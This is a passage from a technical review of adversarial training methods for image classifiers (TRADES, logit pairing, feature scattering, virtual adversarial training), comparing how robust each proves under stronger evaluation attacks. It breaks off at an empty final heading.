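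Wang and Zhang recommend the most confusing class because it is much stronger than the least likely class and less prone to label leaking than FGSM. Their table supports the first reason better than the second. With a random start, FGSM and the most confusing class differ by only 0.4 points under 7-step PGD and 0.5 points under 20-step PGD. The most confusing class has a clear lead only in the FGSM column, which is the weaker test. The random start accounted for most of the improvement, and the choice of target mattered mainly without one. Even with the most confusing class, label leaking and gradient masking came back at perturbation limits of 12 or 16.

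Random targets, which this experiment omitted, probably make for a somewhat stronger attack on trained networks than the least likely class does. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, used both to attack networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Random targets caused more errors in three of their four networks with plain adversarial training.

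Choosing a target adds little computation unless the attack tries every class. A random target adds none, and the other two require one forward pass on the clean image, which takes less computation than a single PGD step. Trying every class takes 999 searches per image on ImageNet. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) left that attack out of their ImageNet tests in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* because it could take several days on 50 GPUs, and a training loop would have to run it at every update.

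### The other half of Bilateral Adversarial Training

Wang and Zhang's full method also perturbs the label. A label is normally a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the entry for class k is −log p_k, which is largest for the classes with the lowest predicted probability. To raise the loss, the method moves some weight from the true class to these unlikely classes and almost none to the most confusing one. On CIFAR-10 the true class keeps roughly 50% to 90% of the weight. If the wrong classes all have the same probability, the result is label smoothing, an older technique that spreads the moved weight evenly among them.

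Most of the improvement came from changing the labels. Under 20-step PGD, the network trained against attacks aimed at the most confusing class scored 43.4% with ordinary labels, 53.3% with label smoothing and 55.3% with perturbed labels. Perturbed labels also raised the score of Wang and Zhang's reproduction of Mądry and colleagues' network from 47.6% to 53.2%, with no change to the attack on the image.

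The best result was 63.7% under 100-step PGD, compared with 47.2% for the copy of Mądry and colleagues' network. There were reasons to doubt this result from the start. The network was trained with a limit of 4 and tested with a limit of 8, and it is odd for a smaller training perturbation to give better protection against a larger one. Switching the test from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowered the score to 60.7%, and 1,000 steps lowered it to 59.3%. On the copy of Mądry and colleagues' network, the margin attack was slightly weaker than the cross-entropy attack. Wang and Zhang also tried to make the gradients small so that gradient attacks would fail regardless of the number of steps, which could equally describe gradient masking. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists Bilateral Adversarial Training among four defences whose robustness earlier tests had overestimated.

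### Adversarial logit pairing

The sled-dog argument had more influence on ImageNet work. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, scaled PGD training to ImageNet using 53 GPUs for about six days. They cited a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues to report accuracy under targeted attacks, because untargeted ones can succeed by changing the predicted dog breed to a similar one. They used targeted attacks in all their ImageNet training and tests.

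Their method trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images and adds a penalty on the squared distance between the logits of each clean image and those of its attacked version. The penalty is meant to teach the network that the two are the same picture, which a shared class label does not convey. They tested Inception v3 against attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255, up to 10 steps, and random and least likely targets, and reported the lowest accuracy over all these attacks. It was 3.9% with targeted PGD training alone and 27.9% with logit pairing.

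Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model from the official code release. Raising the number of steps from the default 20 to 100 was already enough to lower its accuracy significantly. They then ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with the same limit of 16/255:

- **Targeted test, random classes.** The model gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images and the correct class for 0.6%.
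- **Untargeted test.** The model gave the correct class for 0.1% of images.

The model showed gradient masking. Around some images its loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and attacks took more steps but still succeeded. Targeted training cannot fully explain the failure, because the model failed against targeted attacks, the kind it had trained on.

The refutation is incomplete. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released. Mosbach and colleagues add that the attacked model's classification loss had used only clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended a mixture of clean and attacked images. Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested another released model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, and lowered its accuracy under random targets from 31.8% to 3.6% by using 400 steps and 100 restarts.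 They also trained their own networks on attacks towards the least likely class. Under the same strong test, logit pairing raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% when half the training images were clean, and from 16.3% to 16.5% when all were attacked. The method may therefore help a little, but much less than originally reported.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected that the training attack was targeted. A targeted attack lowers the loss on some other class instead of raising the loss on the true one, so it no longer solves the inner maximization of the min-max problem. Mosbach and colleagues compared training with targeted and untargeted attacks, without logit pairing. Both tests in the table use targeted attacks with 400 steps and 100 restarts.

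| Attacked share of training images | Training attack | Clean | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Untargeted | 54.7 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| Half | Least likely class | 46.3 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| All | Untargeted | 19.6 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| All | Least likely class | 41.2 | 16.3 | 21.8 |

Only the top half of the table supports Mosbach and colleagues' claim that these results confirm the advantage of untargeted training. When every training image was attacked, the untargeted network hardly learned the task, with a clean accuracy of 19.6%. Mądry and colleagues had seen something similar in small MNIST networks, which ended up predicting one fixed class when trained against PGD. With a limit as large as 16/255, the network can at least learn something when trained against a weaker targeted attack.

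### Feature denoising

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained much stronger ImageNet networks with random targets. They used 30 PGD steps at a limit of 16/255, no clean images, and 128 GPUs. They also added four blocks to a 152-layer network that average its internal features over the image to suppress the noise an attack creates in them. They followed Kannan and colleagues' test protocol, which counts any error, even if the model doesn't predict the target class.

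Xie and colleagues published only targeted results for attacks with full access to the model. Qin and colleagues later ran an untargeted attack on the published networks, using the first 1,000 test images.

| Network | Clean | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, 2,000 steps | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without denoising | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 6.3 |
| With denoising | 65.3 | 55.7 | 42.6 | 7.5 |

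The targeted result holds up, unlike the one for logit pairing. Accuracy levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so a longer search would probably not have changed it much. A network based on the method also won a 2018 competition in which the attackers had no access to the model. It classified 50.6% of images correctly under all 48 attacks. But accuracy was very low under the untargeted attack, and the advantage of the denoising blocks shrank from 3.4 percentage points to 1.2, or 12 images out of 1,000.

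Wang and Zhang's ImageNet experiment shows that the ranking of two methods can depend heavily on the test. They trained a network with two steps towards the most confusing class and compared it with a network of the same depth, which appears from the numbers to be Xie and colleagues' network without denoising. Under 100 steps towards random targets, Xie and colleagues' network scored 41.7% and Wang and Zhang's scored 26.6%. Under 100 untargeted steps, the two scored 7.3% and 7.4%.

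Qin and colleagues suspect that 16/255 is too large for ImageNet. At that size, their attacked images seemed to contain visible parts of objects from other classes. This may explain why every method scored below 8%, but the targeted and untargeted tests also give conflicting results at 4/255.

### Why random targets miss the nearest class

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while an attack on a random target succeeds only if it produces that class. For example, if an allowed perturbation can make a network classify an ImageNet picture of a husky as any of five other breeds but nothing else, an ideal untargeted attack always succeeds on that picture. An ideal attack on a random target succeeds for only 5 of the 999 wrong classes, or 0.5% of the time. Testing only with random targets would therefore make the network look almost perfectly robust on a picture where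 it has no robustness.

Qin and colleagues' measurements at 4/255 fit this closely. Random-target attacks made a network with standard adversarial training predict the target class for 0.5% of images, while the untargeted attack lowered its accuracy from 69.2% to 39.7%.

Training with random targets has the same weakness. Xie and colleagues went through the data 110 times, so the chance that a given image was ever attacked toward its closest wrong class was only about 10%. A network can also learn from other images of the same class, but ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so any particular wrong class was the target in only about 140 of the roughly 140,000 attacks on those images. The classes easiest for an attacker to reach therefore had almost no influence on the weights.

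The untargeted test can fairly be criticized for counting a confusion between two dog breeds as heavily as one between a dog and an airplane. Random targets don't solve that problem, because they measure robustness against the average class. If some confusions are harmless, the test should exclude them and then look for the worst of the remaining classes. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack is stronger if it can produce a chosen class than if it can only cause some error, but that a defence robust only to targeted attacks is weaker than one robust to untargeted attacks. They argue that the recommendation Kannan and colleagues relied on was advice for evaluating attacks, and did not extend to training a network or showing that a defence is secure.

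The most confusing class goes some way towards closing this gap, because it aims at a neighbour, though not always at the nearest one.

Qin and colleagues returned to the untargeted objective for their own ImageNet training and lowered the perturbation limit to 4/255. Under their untargeted attack, standard adversarial training with 30 steps kept 39.7% accuracy and a retrained network with denoising blocks kept 38.9%, so denoising no longer helped. In their own method, the inner search maximizes the difference between the loss and a linear prediction based on the gradient at the clean image, and the network is then trained to reduce that difference. On a nearly linear loss surface, a short search comes close to the worst perturbation, which makes gradient masking unlikely. With two steps per search, the method reached 47.0% and cut the training time from 36 hours to 7. At 16/255 it scored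 6.1%, no better than the networks trained on random targets.

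## Up to 2019: attacking the model's own prediction instead of the label

Choosing a target class at random keeps the true label out of the perturbation, but the chosen class is seldom the easiest to reach. An attack can also avoid both the label and a target by searching for the small change to the input that most alters the model's output.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, gave the attacker this objective. It maximizes the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and the altered input:

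D(δ) = KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) = Σ pᵢ(x) · log( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for input x, and the sum runs over the classes. D is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If the model were certain of one class, D would equal the cross-entropy on that class. The attack therefore uses the model's current prediction in place of the label, which is why Miyato and colleagues call it "virtual".

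Training then updates the weights to minimize the cross-entropy on the clean, labelled inputs plus D at the perturbation the attack found. The update treats p(x) as a constant, so D moves the prediction on the altered input towards the prediction on the clean input, not the reverse.

Virtual adversarial training was meant to improve accuracy on clean inputs, especially when few of them have labels. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) compared the method with training on random perturbations and with label-based adversarial training. The figures are percentage error rates on clean test images. On MNIST with all labels, the label-based and virtual attacks used the same measure of perturbation size.

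| Data and number of labels | No perturbation | Random | Label-based attack | Virtual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| MNIST, 100 | – | 6.81 | – | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67 | 6.30 | – | 5.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | – | 18.56 | – | 14.87 |

The advantage over random perturbations is largest where labels are scarce. Both methods also train on the unlabelled images and differ only in how they choose the direction of the perturbation. None of these numbers measures robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library that includes the attack, likewise describes the attack's purpose as making the trained model smooth rather than causing misclassification.

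### Why the search cannot start at the clean image

FGSM follows the gradient of the cross-entropy at the clean image. The same step is useless for D, because D is smooth and reaches its minimum, zero, at δ = 0. The gradient is zero at that point, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves.

Close to the clean image, D is approximately ½ · δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0. Among perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one that maximizes this expression lies along the dominant eigenvector of H, which is the direction in which D curves upwards most steeply. Computing that eigenvector directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of input values. Miyato and colleagues approximate it by power iteration:

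1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at a tiny distance ξ along d (they used one millionth). Since the gradient at the clean image is zero, this one is approximately ξ · Hd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d. Each repetition brings d closer to the dominant eigenvector.
4. Return δ = ε · d.

In their experiments, more than one repetition brought no substantial improvement. This may be because H has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues for K classes. The class probabilities sum to 1, so they can vary in only K − 1 independent ways. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a single multiplication by H confines d to at most nine dimensions, even though each image has 3,072 colour values.

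Multi-step attacks can use a simpler remedy, which is to start at a small random distance from the clean image and climb from there.

Under both remedies, whether the attack makes the model less or more certain of its prediction can depend on chance. The quadratic approximation has the same value for δ and −δ, so it does not distinguish between the two effects. Take a linear model with two classes that gives its predicted class a probability of 99%. Lowering the logit difference by 1 gives D = 0.0070, while raising it by 1 gives only 0.0037, so the exact maximum lies in the direction that makes the model less certain. But the gradient of D always points away from the clean prediction. If the random start happens to make this model more certain, every later step makes it more certain still, and the attack ends at the wrong maximum. An attack on a deep network with ten classes has more ways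 to avoid this outcome, so this is a possible weakness of the objective, not a measured one.

### The derivation of TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at nearly the same objective by breaking the error under attack into its components. They derive their method, TRADES, for two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1 and a model that predicts the sign of a score f(x).

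An attack within the limit ε can succeed on an input for two reasons. The model may already be wrong on the clean input, which Zhang and colleagues call natural error. Or the model may be right, but with a decision boundary closer than ε, which they call boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

They give an example in which natural error and robust error conflict. The interval from 0 to 1 consists of stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

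Neither kind of error has a useful gradient, so each needs a smooth upper bound. For natural error, an ordinary classification loss on the clean input will do. The bound on boundary error takes two steps:

1. Boundary error counts the inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which some allowed x′ has a score of the opposite sign, so that f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. Dropping the condition "classifies correctly" can only increase the count. The label disappears from the expression at this point.
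2. A smooth loss φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative then replaces the count. The bound becomes the average of the maximum over x′ of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ), for any positive λ.

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss ℓ and train the weights to minimize the average of

ℓ( f(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of ℓ( f(x), f(x′) )

The first term penalizes wrong predictions on clean images. The second penalizes predictions that change nearby, with ℓ measuring how far the prediction on x′ is from the prediction on x. When ℓ is cross-entropy, the attacker's problem is the same as maximizing KL divergence, because the two differ only by the entropy of the clean prediction, which doesn't depend on x′. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, point out that Zhang and colleagues' formula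 and released code put the two predictions in opposite orders. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order changes the loss, though Zhang and colleagues allow either. The code uses the same order as the formula for D above.

The theory supports this loss less firmly than the name "theoretically principled" suggests. It covers only two classes, and extending it to ten is a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues prove that no better bound of this kind holds for every distribution of data, but the bound may still be inaccurate for photographs. They also tested it on a network trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3. The bound exceeded the measured error by 0.006 to 0.007, which they took as evidence that it was tight. But the measured error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error it was meant to approximate.

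### Which part of TRADES is the attack

It is easy to describe TRADES as adversarial training with a KL attack, but it differs from the standard method in both losses.

| Method | The attacker maximizes | The weights minimize |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Cross-entropy on the label, altered image | The same |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Cross-entropy on a label or target, altered image | Cross-entropy on clean and altered images, plus a distance between their logits |
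| Virtual adversarial training | KL divergence between the two predictions | Cross-entropy on the clean image, plus the KL divergence |
| TRADES | KL divergence between the two predictions | Cross-entropy on the clean image, plus the KL divergence times 1/λ |

The TRADES attack uses PGD to maximize the KL divergence. On CIFAR-10 it starts from the clean image plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, because the gradient is zero at the clean image itself. It then takes ten steps of 0.007, keeping the perturbation within 0.031 (about 8/255). The clean cross-entropy and the weight 1/λ appear only in the outer loss.

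The KL attack maximizes the same loss that the model is trained to minimize, as Danskin's theorem requires. The clean term does not depend on the perturbation, so any perturbation that maximizes the KL divergence also maximizes the whole outer loss. An attack on the label would not guarantee this.

Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ while training ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. They tested with 20-step PGD.

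| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Changing the outer loss alone almost doubles robust accuracy from the first row to the last. The attacker's objective is effectively the same in every row, because multiplying it by a constant does not move its maximum and PGD does not use the size of the gradient.

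This makes it hard to credit the headline result to the attack. With 1/λ at 6, a larger network reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Part of that lead did not come from the losses. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) retrained the standard method on a network as deep as the TRADES one and measured 52.9%, against 57.1% for TRADES. Under MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, the scores were 47.1% and 52.6%. TRADES therefore still leads by about five points under the stronger attack, though its clean accuracy is about two points lower. This is good evidence for TRADES as a whole, but measuring the attack's contribution requires an experiment that keeps the outer loss and replaces only the attacker's KL divergence with cross-entropy.

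Some of the original tests were too weak to be informative. Zhang and colleagues reported 81.2% accuracy for the same network under a Carlini-Wagner-style attack, only 3.7 points below its clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues tuned that attack's settings and measured 65.0% accuracy on 1,000 test images, while a PGD attack gave 55.4%. TRADES has better support from a 2018 competition on Tiny ImageNet, in which other entrants designed the attacks. Zhang and colleagues' entry placed first among about 2,000 submissions, and attackers needed perturbations 11.4% larger on average to defeat it than to defeat the runner-up.

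### When the clean prediction is already wrong

If the model is right and confident, maximizing the KL divergence is almost the same as maximizing cross-entropy on the true label, because the model's prediction nearly matches the label. The two attacks differ when the model is wrong. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the true class a probability of 0.30 on the clean image. The attacker can choose between perturbations A and B.

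| | Clean image | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Prediction | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Cross-entropy on the true label | 1.20 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| KL divergence from the clean prediction | 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy picks B and makes the error worse. One that maximizes the KL divergence picks A, which corrects it.

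The weight update then brings the predictions on A and on the clean image closer together. Virtual adversarial training treats the clean prediction as a constant, so this term lowers the probability of the true class on A from 0.60 towards 0.30. This trains the model to repeat its mistake on a nearby image that it had classified correctly. TRADES does less damage because its update changes both predictions. It also raises the probability of the true class on the clean image from 0.30 towards 0.60, and the clean cross-entropy term helps raise it.

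The problem comes from the first step of the bound on boundary error, which drops the condition that the prediction is correct. Boundary error excludes inputs that the model already gets wrong, because natural error counts them. Without the condition, the attacker also perturbs these inputs, where an unstable prediction might be welcome. The network with 1/λ = 6 misclassifies about 15% of clean test images, and early in training, when the model has learned little, it misclassifies a much larger share of the training images.

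MART, described in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024), avoids this by using the label to treat misclassified images separately. But the attack then needs labels again, and doing without them turned out to be useful.

### Training on images without labels

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on fewer than half of its test images. More training images should narrow this gap. Most of the failures on test images happen because the attack changes the network's prediction. An attacker can search for such changes without knowing the label, so the extra images may not need labels.

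Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. tested this idea independently in 2019. Both first studied a simple model with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. Earlier work had shown that learning a robust classifier in this model takes more examples than learning an accurate one, by a factor that grows roughly as √d. Both groups proved that the additional examples can be unlabelled. In Uesato et al.'s version, one labelled example is enough with on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones.

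For photographs, Carmon and colleagues used a three-step procedure:

1. They trained an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. They had it assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the uncurated collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.
3. They trained a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss.

The new network was 62.5% accurate under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for Zhang and colleagues' network. Its clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 84.9%. Without adversarial training, the same images and pseudo-labels gave a robust accuracy of 0%, so the images improve robustness only when the network is also trained against an attack.

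They used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, to measure how much missing labels reduce robust accuracy. With a limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using the true labels for those images instead raised it only to 86.4%.

The attack in this procedure ignores labels, but the clean term of the loss still uses the pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues also tried a version without pseudo-labels, closer to virtual adversarial training. It gave only a limited benefit over training on labelled images alone, and the procedure with pseudo-labels was 3 to 6 points better.

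Uesato and colleagues compared the two ingredients more directly. They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed those of up to 32,000 others, and trained on the unlabelled images in three ways:

- **Online targets.** The attacker maximizes the KL divergence from the model's current prediction, as in virtual adversarial training but with several PGD steps.
- **Fixed targets.** An ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels once, and the attacker maximizes cross-entropy on them.
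- **Both.** The loss is the sum of the other two.

The combination scored 54.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 55.5% for a network trained with all the true labels and 32.5% for one trained on the 4,000 labelled images alone. Online targets, the weakest of the three, still improved on the best method without unlabelled images by 12.9 points and on an adapted version of virtual adversarial training by 6.4. Fixed targets did significantly better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, and about equally well on SVHN. So unlabelled images help even without a label-free attack, and attacking guessed labels works at least as well.

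Wrong guesses also did little harm. Uesato and colleagues changed a share of the fixed targets to random wrong classes. Robust accuracy hardly fell until more than 20% of the targets were wrong, and it fell by less than 10 points when half were wrong. A poor classifier's errors, which are more systematic, had little effect up to a rate of 23%. They infer that unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions stable, which it can learn even when the label is wrong. This gives some reason to think that misclassified images do limited damage in TRADES too, although in TRADES the wrong target changes as the model learns.

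The size of the gain depends on the test. Uesato and colleagues also used the combined method to train on the full CIFAR-10 training set plus images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Layers | 20-step PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 34 | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| Combined | 100,000 | 34 | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| Combined | 200,000 | 34 | 62.18% | 53.35% |
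| Combined | 500,000 | 34 | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| Combined | 200,000 | 106 | 63.65% | 56.30% |

The 34-layer network that Uesato and colleagues trained with 200,000 extra images beats TRADES by 5.1 points under PGD and 0.8 under MultiTargeted. Most of the improvement under MultiTargeted came with the deeper network, which they tried because the smaller one could no longer fit its training data. Carmon and colleagues did not use MultiTargeted, so they had not tested their 7-point gain as stringently.

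The two groups also got opposite results from using 500,000 images, which helped Carmon and colleagues but hurt Uesato and colleagues. Uesato's group blames images that belong to none of the ten classes. Carmon's group had trained its selection network to recognize such images as an eleventh class, which may have given it a cleaner set.

### Measuring the spread of the probabilities

Fakorede and colleagues proposed a measure that does not come from information theory, as cross-entropy and KL divergence do. It resembles a standard deviation, but takes the spread around the probability of the true class instead of around the mean:

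M = √( Σ (pₖ − p_y)² / (K − 1) )

M is small when the wrong classes are about as probable as the true one, so an attacker can try to minimize it. Unlike the KL divergence between two predictions, M can't be computed without the true label.

As an attack objective, M has the same defect as cross-entropy. In the three-class example, where perturbation A leaves the prediction correct and B makes it wrong, M is about 0.03 for A and 0.33 for B, so an attacker minimizing M also picks A. M is lowest when all classes are equally probable, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing one wrong class far ahead of the true one.

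Fakorede and colleagues show that minimizing M can produce adversarial examples, but they do not train on them. In their main method, the attack still maximizes cross-entropy, and M is added to the outer loss so that training increases it. They apply this term only to altered images that the model still classifies correctly, because on the others a larger M could push the true class further down. They report that adding M to standard adversarial training and to TRADES improves robustness under AutoAttack. Since the attack's objective is unchanged, the improvement comes from the new outer loss.

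## 2019: feature scattering and its later re-evaluation

The KL attack doesn't use the label, but it still perturbs each image separately. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) proposed a label-free attack that perturbs a whole batch of training images together. The same two researchers developed Bilateral Adversarial Training. Their feature scattering network for CIFAR-10 appeared to beat PGD training by more than 25 percentage points, but in stronger tests in 2020 it was about 7 points behind.

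### The argument against using labels

Zhang and Wang objected to label-guided attacks partly because of label leaking. They thought the available remedies were poor because running more attack steps slows training in proportion, and aiming at a wrong class doesn't fully stop the leak.

They also objected that these attacks don't take into account how images relate to each other. Natural images fill only a small, structured part of the space of possible pixel values, and similar images lie close together in it. A label-guided attack pushes each image towards the decision boundary regardless of where the other images are. Zhang and Wang argued that this shrinks or tilts the shape of the training data, so the network learns from a distorted version of it. They wanted perturbations that spread the images out instead. They supported this argument with a drawing of two-dimensional data and findings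 from earlier work but gave no proof, so the case depends on their experiments.

### How the attack works

For each batch of n images, one training update has six steps:

1. Add random noise within the perturbation limit to every image.
2. Run the clean and the noisy images through the network and keep each image's logits as its "features".
3. Compute the cosine distance between every clean image i and every noisy image j: Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(fᵢ, f′ⱼ). This is 0 if the two lists of logits point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
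4. Match the clean images with the noisy ones as cheaply as possible. The cost of this matching is the distance D.
5. Move every colour value by the full limit ε in the direction that increases D, then clip the result.
6. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the altered images, using smoothed labels.

The fourth step is an optimal transport problem. With equal weights, each clean image has 1/n to give away, each noisy image must receive 1/n, and Tᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from i to j:

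D = min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

Zhang and Wang approximate the best T with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts from the matrix with entries exp(−Cᵢⱼ / 0.01) and alternately rescales its rows and columns until each sums to 1/n. The attack must first add noise to the clean images because the gradient of D, like that of the KL divergence, is zero there.

The attacker maximizes D while the weights are trained to minimize cross-entropy, so the method is no longer a min-max problem and Danskin's theorem does not apply to its updates. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that it departs from the min-max formulation and classify it as bilevel optimization, the general term for one optimization problem nested inside another.

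### A batch of two images

To see what the matching does, suppose the batch contains a cat and a dog, and the network has only these two classes. The clean cat has logits (1, 0) and the clean dog has (0, 1). Suppose the attack can rotate each image's logit vector by 60 degrees in either direction, so it can turn the two vectors towards each other or away from each other.

| | Towards each other | Away from each other |
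|---|---|---|
| Altered cat's logits | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.50, −0.87 |
| Altered dog's logits | 0.87, 0.50 | −0.87, 0.50 |
| Predictions | Both wrong | Both correct |
| Cost of matching each image with itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost of matching each image with the other | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Transport distance D | 0.13 | 0.50 |

An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy turns the cat and dog images towards each other, and the network misclassifies both. If each image could only be matched with itself, D would be 0.50 whether the images turned towards each other or apart. Optimal transport can also match each image with the other. When the cat and the dog nearly trade places, the batch as a whole hardly changes, so D is small. An attacker that maximizes D therefore turns them apart. This moves both into empty regions, which is the scattering that Zhang and Wang wanted, but the network still classifies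 both correctly.

A real batch has many images of each class. The attack takes only one step from a noisy start, where the lowest-cost match for an image is usually itself or a close lookalike. With the Sinkhorn regularization set to 0.01, an extra cost of 0.01 makes a match about 2.7 times less likely. Images with almost parallel logits, which mostly belong to the same class, therefore share their matches. The attack probably pushes each image away from the whole group that shares its matches, in whatever direction is easiest.

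There is some evidence that this objective produces a weak attack. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, trained networks to identify 251 speakers by voice, and used feature scattering as an attack in both training and testing. Forty steps of feature scattering reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0%, but reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 97.3% to 96.4%. Forty steps of ordinary PGD reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 75.6%.

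### The original results

Zhang and Wang compared their method with 7-step PGD training, using the same wide 28-layer architecture and a limit of 8/255 for both. The margin attack in the table is PGD on the margin loss, and the figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Data and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 20 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
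| CIFAR-10, PGD | 85.7 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10, feature scattering | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |
| SVHN, PGD | 93.9 | 47.9 | 46.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| SVHN, feature scattering | 96.2 | 62.9 | 52.0 | 61.3 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 59.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100, feature scattering | 73.9 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 30.6 |

Feature scattering did best in every comparison while using a one-step attack, and it also had higher clean accuracy. To find out why, Zhang and Wang repeated the CIFAR-10 training, changing only the perturbations.

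| Training perturbation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Margin, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.3 | 29.9 | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| Guided by the true label | 86.9 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Each image matched with itself | 87.4 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 50.6 |
| Each image matched equally with all others | 90.0 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Optimal transport | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 60.6 |

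These results do little to support the complaint about label leaking. An attack that matches each image with itself uses no labels, yet training on it gave almost the same robust accuracy as training on the true-label attack. In these tests, nearly all the improvement came from the optimal transport matching.

### Warning signs

The accuracy of the PGD-trained networks hardly depends on the test attack's loss or number of steps, but the accuracy of the feature-scattering networks depends on both. On SVHN, their accuracy fell from 62.9% to 52.0% when PGD took 100 steps instead of 20, so the shorter attack had missed many errors. On CIFAR-100, replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered their accuracy from 47.2% to 34.6% at the same number of steps. Feature scattering's lead over PGD training on SVHN shrank from 15 points under the weakest of the four attacks to 3.5 under the strongest.

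The random-noise row is even stranger, because a network trained on noise kept 29.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while an ordinary network scored 0.0%. Goodfellow and colleagues had shown in 2014 that training on noise gives almost no protection against FGSM. Since the other settings were the same in every row, the noise-trained network also trained on smoothed labels. Smoothing might explain both its accuracy and why one-step training on the true label reached 56.0%, when 7-step PGD training with ordinary labels reached only 44.9%.

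Zhang and Wang checked for gradient masking by attacking their network with perturbations computed on two other networks. Perturbations from an undefended network left its accuracy at 89.0%, and those from a second feature-scattering network left it at 81.6%. They concluded that the robustness was real. But adversarially trained networks generally resist perturbations from undefended ones, so the first result is weak evidence of how the network would fare when attacked directly. And if feature scattering makes gradients point in an unhelpful direction, a second network trained the same way would probably produce poor perturbations too.

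### What broke it

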